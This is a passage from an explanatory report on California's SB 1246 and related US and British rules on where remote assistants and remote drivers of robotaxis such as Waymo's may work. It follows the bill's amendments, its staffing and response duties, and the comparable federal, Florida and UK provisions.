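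The location rule was partly a response to Waymo's disclosure. The first analysis of the bill, the Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), states that news of the Philippine centres had raised concerns about delay and about the agents' knowledge of California's rules. The committee, which Cortese chairs, passed the bill by eight votes to three.

SEIU California, the state branch of a large service workers' union, sponsored the bill. The union and Cortese gave the same two reasons for the location and licence rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). The union's letter of support was mostly about emergencies such as the San Francisco power cut, which a location rule would not have prevented. The state's firefighters also backed the licence requirement. A company would have faced a $5,000 penalty for each violation of the location, licence or staffing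 rules, and three violations would have been grounds for suspending its permit.

The staffing rule would have changed Waymo's operation far more than the location rule. It required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. During the power cut, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected part of San Francisco. If all had been on the road at once, the rule would have required 277 remote workers for them, about four times the 70 Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet in February.

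The evidence did not support that ratio. The Senate Committee on Transportation's staff found studies that recommended anything from two to twelve vehicles per person. The experiment they described most fully, by Bogg and Birrell, found that people supervised simulated vehicles best when they had five to seven each. People with only three tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and intervene needlessly, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). The experiment tested people who monitor vehicles, but Waymo's agents wait for requests, so the results are of little use for deciding how many agents Waymo needs.

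The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars request help. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (Reason Foundation, 2026), it also called the California licence an arbitrary restriction and criticised the bill for treating assistants like drivers. The objection to a fixed ratio is sound, since a fleet that requests help twice as often needs roughly twice as many agents. But a rule based on requests would need figures that all seven companies withheld from Markey.

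The bill's industry opponents also objected to treating assistants as drivers, and asked the legislature to wait for new rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Aurora, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox had registered opposition by June. Waymo was not on the committees' lists in April or June, although its trade association was.

### How the assistants dropped out

The location rule for assistants survived the state Senate but not the Assembly, the legislature's lower house.

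| Text of SB 1246 | Who must be in the United States | Driving licence | Minimum remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians | California licence for all of them | One per three robotaxis |
| 18 May | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians | California licence for all of them | One per five robotaxis |
| Law of 30 September | Remote drivers | Valid in California, for remote drivers | None |

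The Senate Committee on Appropriations amended the bill on 14 May, and the Senate then passed it 27 to 9. Senator Dave Cortese's office was still promoting it as a way to keep remote assistants in the United States.

The main change came with a hearing on 22 June. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended deleting the staffing ratio and the licence requirement for remote assistants. They pointed out that only residents can get a California licence, so the bill would have excluded Americans in other states, including Waymo's agents in Arizona and Michigan. They added that the US Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of state laws that require people to live in a state to work there. They also wrote that remote assistants do not perform any part of the dynamic driving task and so should not need an American licence.

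These are good reasons to drop the licence requirement, but they don't resolve where agents should be allowed to work. A rule that requires agents to be in the United States, but lets them work in any state, does not favour Californians over other Americans. An agent who never drives can still have a slow connection or be out of reach of an American court.

SEIU's remaining argument for the location rule was that because driverless vehicles replace drivers in the United States, all the new jobs they create should be there too. The committee's staff reported this argument without answering it, and their recommended amendments did not mention location.

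The location rule for assistants had apparently been removed by 1 July. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) summarises the amended bill and lists no location rule for anyone, though the final text contains one for remote drivers. No legislator seems to have explained publicly why the rule for assistants was dropped. Most likely, the Assembly accepted the industry's distinction between advice and driving for location as well as for licences.

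The Assembly passed the final version 65 to 11 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to it 28 to 7 the next day. One of the union's local branches called the bill "good news" in *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* (SEIU 1021, 2026), although the bill no longer protected the assistants' jobs.

### Does the law cover Waymo's agents?

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States from 1 July 2028 but sets no such requirement for remote assistants. The rule therefore almost certainly doesn't cover Waymo's agents in the Philippines.

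The law defines a remote assistant much as SAE defines remote assistance, and adds that the person can give the vehicle revised goals or tasks. This closely fits an agent who tells a Waymo car which lane is closed by cones, and probably also one who proposes a path round a lorry. The law defines a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the "dynamic driving task fallback" in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating. The fallback is what a driver or the automated driving system does after a failure, such as bringing the car to a safe stop.

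A court would probably reject a challenge to this reading based on Koopman's argument that advice can amount to driving, because both the law and the California DMV's new rules treat advice that helps a car continue its trip as assistance. Critics could still make that challenge, because the text of the rules, the *Order to Adopt*, follows SAE in counting manoeuvre planning as part of the driving task.

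The law leaves some room for dispute because its definitions apply only to one chapter of the vehicle code, and the location rule is in another. A court could still apply those definitions or use the DMV's, and the Philippine agents appear to be assistants under either set.

The legislature also left a statement in the law's opening findings that people "providing remote input" to driverless vehicles must be in the United States, because a longer distance might mean longer delays. Critics make the same argument about delay. The requirement would cover Waymo's agents, but findings explain a law's purpose and do not by themselves impose duties, and the legislature did not enact a matching rule.

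Some descriptions of the law could mislead readers. GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation, marked its summary as verified on 2 October, but the summary still described the March version, which included a location rule for assistants and a 1:3 ratio. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese correctly said that the rule applied only to remote drivers, but also said that they would need a US licence. The law requires a licence "valid for operation in California" and does not specify who must issue it.

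The location rule may not change anything at first, because Tesla's remote drivers are already in Texas and California and Waymo lets only its American staff use its 2 mph tool. The rule would bar companies from moving remote driving abroad later, but the law sets no fine for violations, so the DMV would have to rely on its general powers over permits.

### Enough agents to answer

Another part of the law applies to remote assistants wherever they are, and does more to address the problem that the power cut exposed. From July 2028, a company must have enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions that its own planning shows it may need at once, and enough staff for assistants or remote drivers to respond immediately to every request for support.

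The company estimates its own peak, so it could fall short again if its estimate is too low. The law also excuses a slow response if a wider telecommunications failure, outside the company's direct control, has cut the car's connection. Waymo might have been able to use this exception for some of its cars in December 2025, when mobile networks also failed. The exception would have helped less with the overall backlog, which Waymo blamed on a surge in requests.

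It is also unclear whose requests the duty covers. It appears in a passage about the emergency telephone line, so a company could argue that it covers calls from police and firefighters but not routine questions from cars. If it does cover those questions, no company could guarantee to answer every one immediately. In the earlier queueing example, about 6 per cent of requests had to wait. Regulators will need to decide how long a car may wait.

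This duty is easier to enforce than the location rule. The DMV cannot renew a company's permit or expand the conditions in which its cars may drive unless the company certifies that it complies. Cities and counties can also seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician.

The final law requires less disclosure than the March version about how much the cars depend on people. The March version would have required monthly public figures on incidents in which remote assistants or drivers "exercised" control. Waymo might have reported none, since it says its assistants never control a car. The final law requires quarterly figures, such as technicians' response times and blocked roads, but not the number of answers agents give.

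### The motor vehicle department's rules

On 28 April, before the legislature finished with SB 1246, the California DMV announced new rules on remote staff in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026). The rules set training standards for remote drivers and assistants, along with licensing qualifications and permitting requirements.

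Companies must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, a requirement the legislature created in 2024 that took effect in July 2026. The limit doesn't cover a car's own requests for help, so responses to those can take longer.

The DMV appears not to have banned overseas assistants. In the law signed five months after the new rules, the legislature found that people who help driverless vehicles "may be located" outside the United States. Legislators may have kept that finding from an earlier draft, but they probably would have removed it if the DMV had already ended the practice.

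California's DMV changed its definitions of "remote assistant" and "remote driver" to match SAE's after companies complained that its draft did not fit industry standards, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (California DMV, 2026). The state's rules therefore make the same distinction between the two roles that Waymo does.

But the DMV also requires information that Waymo did not give Markey. A company that wants to run cars without a driver must describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are acceptably safe. The description must include the average and maximum latency between car and assistant, response times, and the tests that show the service can cope with the delays. McNamara had given only median latencies, without a maximum.

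The definition does not require separate figures for each centre, so one average could still hide the difference between Arizona and the Philippines. Even so, the longest delay gives regulators a better guide to the danger than a rule on location would, because an American agent can also have a bad connection.

### The clause for lorries

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill, is the federal proposal closest to what Waymo's critics want. One clause would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers of driverless vehicles to work from the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). In *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), the law firm Sidley suggested that the clause probably reflects concerns about staff abroad raised at a recent Senate hearing.

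The clause would not apply to most robotaxis. Sidley explains that this part of the bill covers commercial motor vehicles, meaning those of at least 10,001 pounds, those that carry large numbers of passengers and those that transport hazardous materials. A fully loaded Jaguar I-Pace, one of Waymo's taxis, weighs roughly 6,000 pounds, so the clause would leave out the only company known to do this work abroad. It would cover Aurora's lorries, but Aurora's remote staff already work in Texas and Pennsylvania.

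For the vehicles it covers, the bill would also be stricter than California's law. Remote assistants would need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle, and some of them would have to obey federal limits on working hours. Nothing in Sidley's summary suggests that the bill would override California's rules for robotaxis.

The clause is a poor way to reduce delay because it allows agents in American territories. Guam is about 9,300 km from San Francisco and Manila about 11,200 km, so light in a straight fibre would reach Guam only about 10 ms sooner. Yet the clause would allow an agent in Guam and forbid one in Manila. It makes more sense as a way to keep jobs and workers under American law.

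AVIA, the trade association that opposed SB 1246, told the House committee that it was "particularly supportive" of the bill's provisions on driverless lorries. It may not have been referring to the location clause. The bill would give AVIA's members national safety rules, and the clause would cost them little if they already use American staff.

The House transportation committee approved the bill on 22 May, but Congress did not pass it before the existing funding law expired on 30 September. Congress extended the current programmes until 11 December, as Obando reported in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (2026). The extension continued funding but did not enact the new clause.

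The bill now has little chance of passing in this Congress. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reported on 6 November that the full House had neither debated nor voted on it, and was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to chair the committee then, wants to use the text as a starting point, so the location clause could return in 2027. Davis, an advocate for transport reform, opposes the bill for reasons unrelated to remote assistants.

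### Other American proposals

The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, matters more for robotaxis because it would set national rules for automated vehicles generally. California's Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the version it reviewed would override all state and local laws on automated vehicles. If Congress passed that version, it could override California's location rule for remote drivers before the rule took effect.

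Neither the California committees nor Sidley mentions a rule in the bill on where remote assistance workers must be located, but their descriptions are brief and may have left one out. If the bill has no such rule, it would take the decision away from the states and leave Waymo free to keep its Philippine centres. The bill had not passed the House when Sidley wrote in the spring, and it too will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

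Markey said in March that he was working on legislation, but it is unclear whether he has introduced a bill on where remote assistants may work. Carter instead asked the Transportation Department to investigate, which could not by itself change the law.

Florida passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2019, long before the hearing. It requires a "remote human operator" to be in the United States and hold an American licence. The term covers a person who engages or monitors a vehicle from a distance. Waymo, which carries passengers in Miami, could argue that its agents do neither, because they only answer requests and don't watch any car continuously. Critics could reply that an agent who studies live video before answering is monitoring the car, if only for a few seconds. Florida's wording is therefore a more serious problem for Waymo than California's new law, though no court seems to have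 ruled on it.

### Britain's approach

In February 2023, three years before the American dispute, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that advises the government on law reform, recommended a ban on overseas remote driving. It advised the government to prohibit people abroad from driving cars on British roads until suitable international agreements were in place, mainly because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. That problem would arise even if the driver were in Calais, which is close enough that distance would add almost no delay.

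The advice concerned people who drive, so agents who only answer a car's questions would probably have fallen outside it, as they do in California. The case for a ban is also weaker for these agents, because the authorities can hold the company responsible if a car acts on an agent's wrong answer, whereas a remote driver can personally commit a driving offence.

Parliament did not include the ban in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's main law on driverless vehicles. The act instead requires licensed operators to detect and deal with problems during driverless journeys. Ministers said in 2025 that they expected the whole system to be in force in the second half of 2027. They can set detailed conditions in regulations, and could use these to restrict where remote staff work. Waymo has a direct interest in their decision because it gave its plans for London as one reason for hiring abroad.
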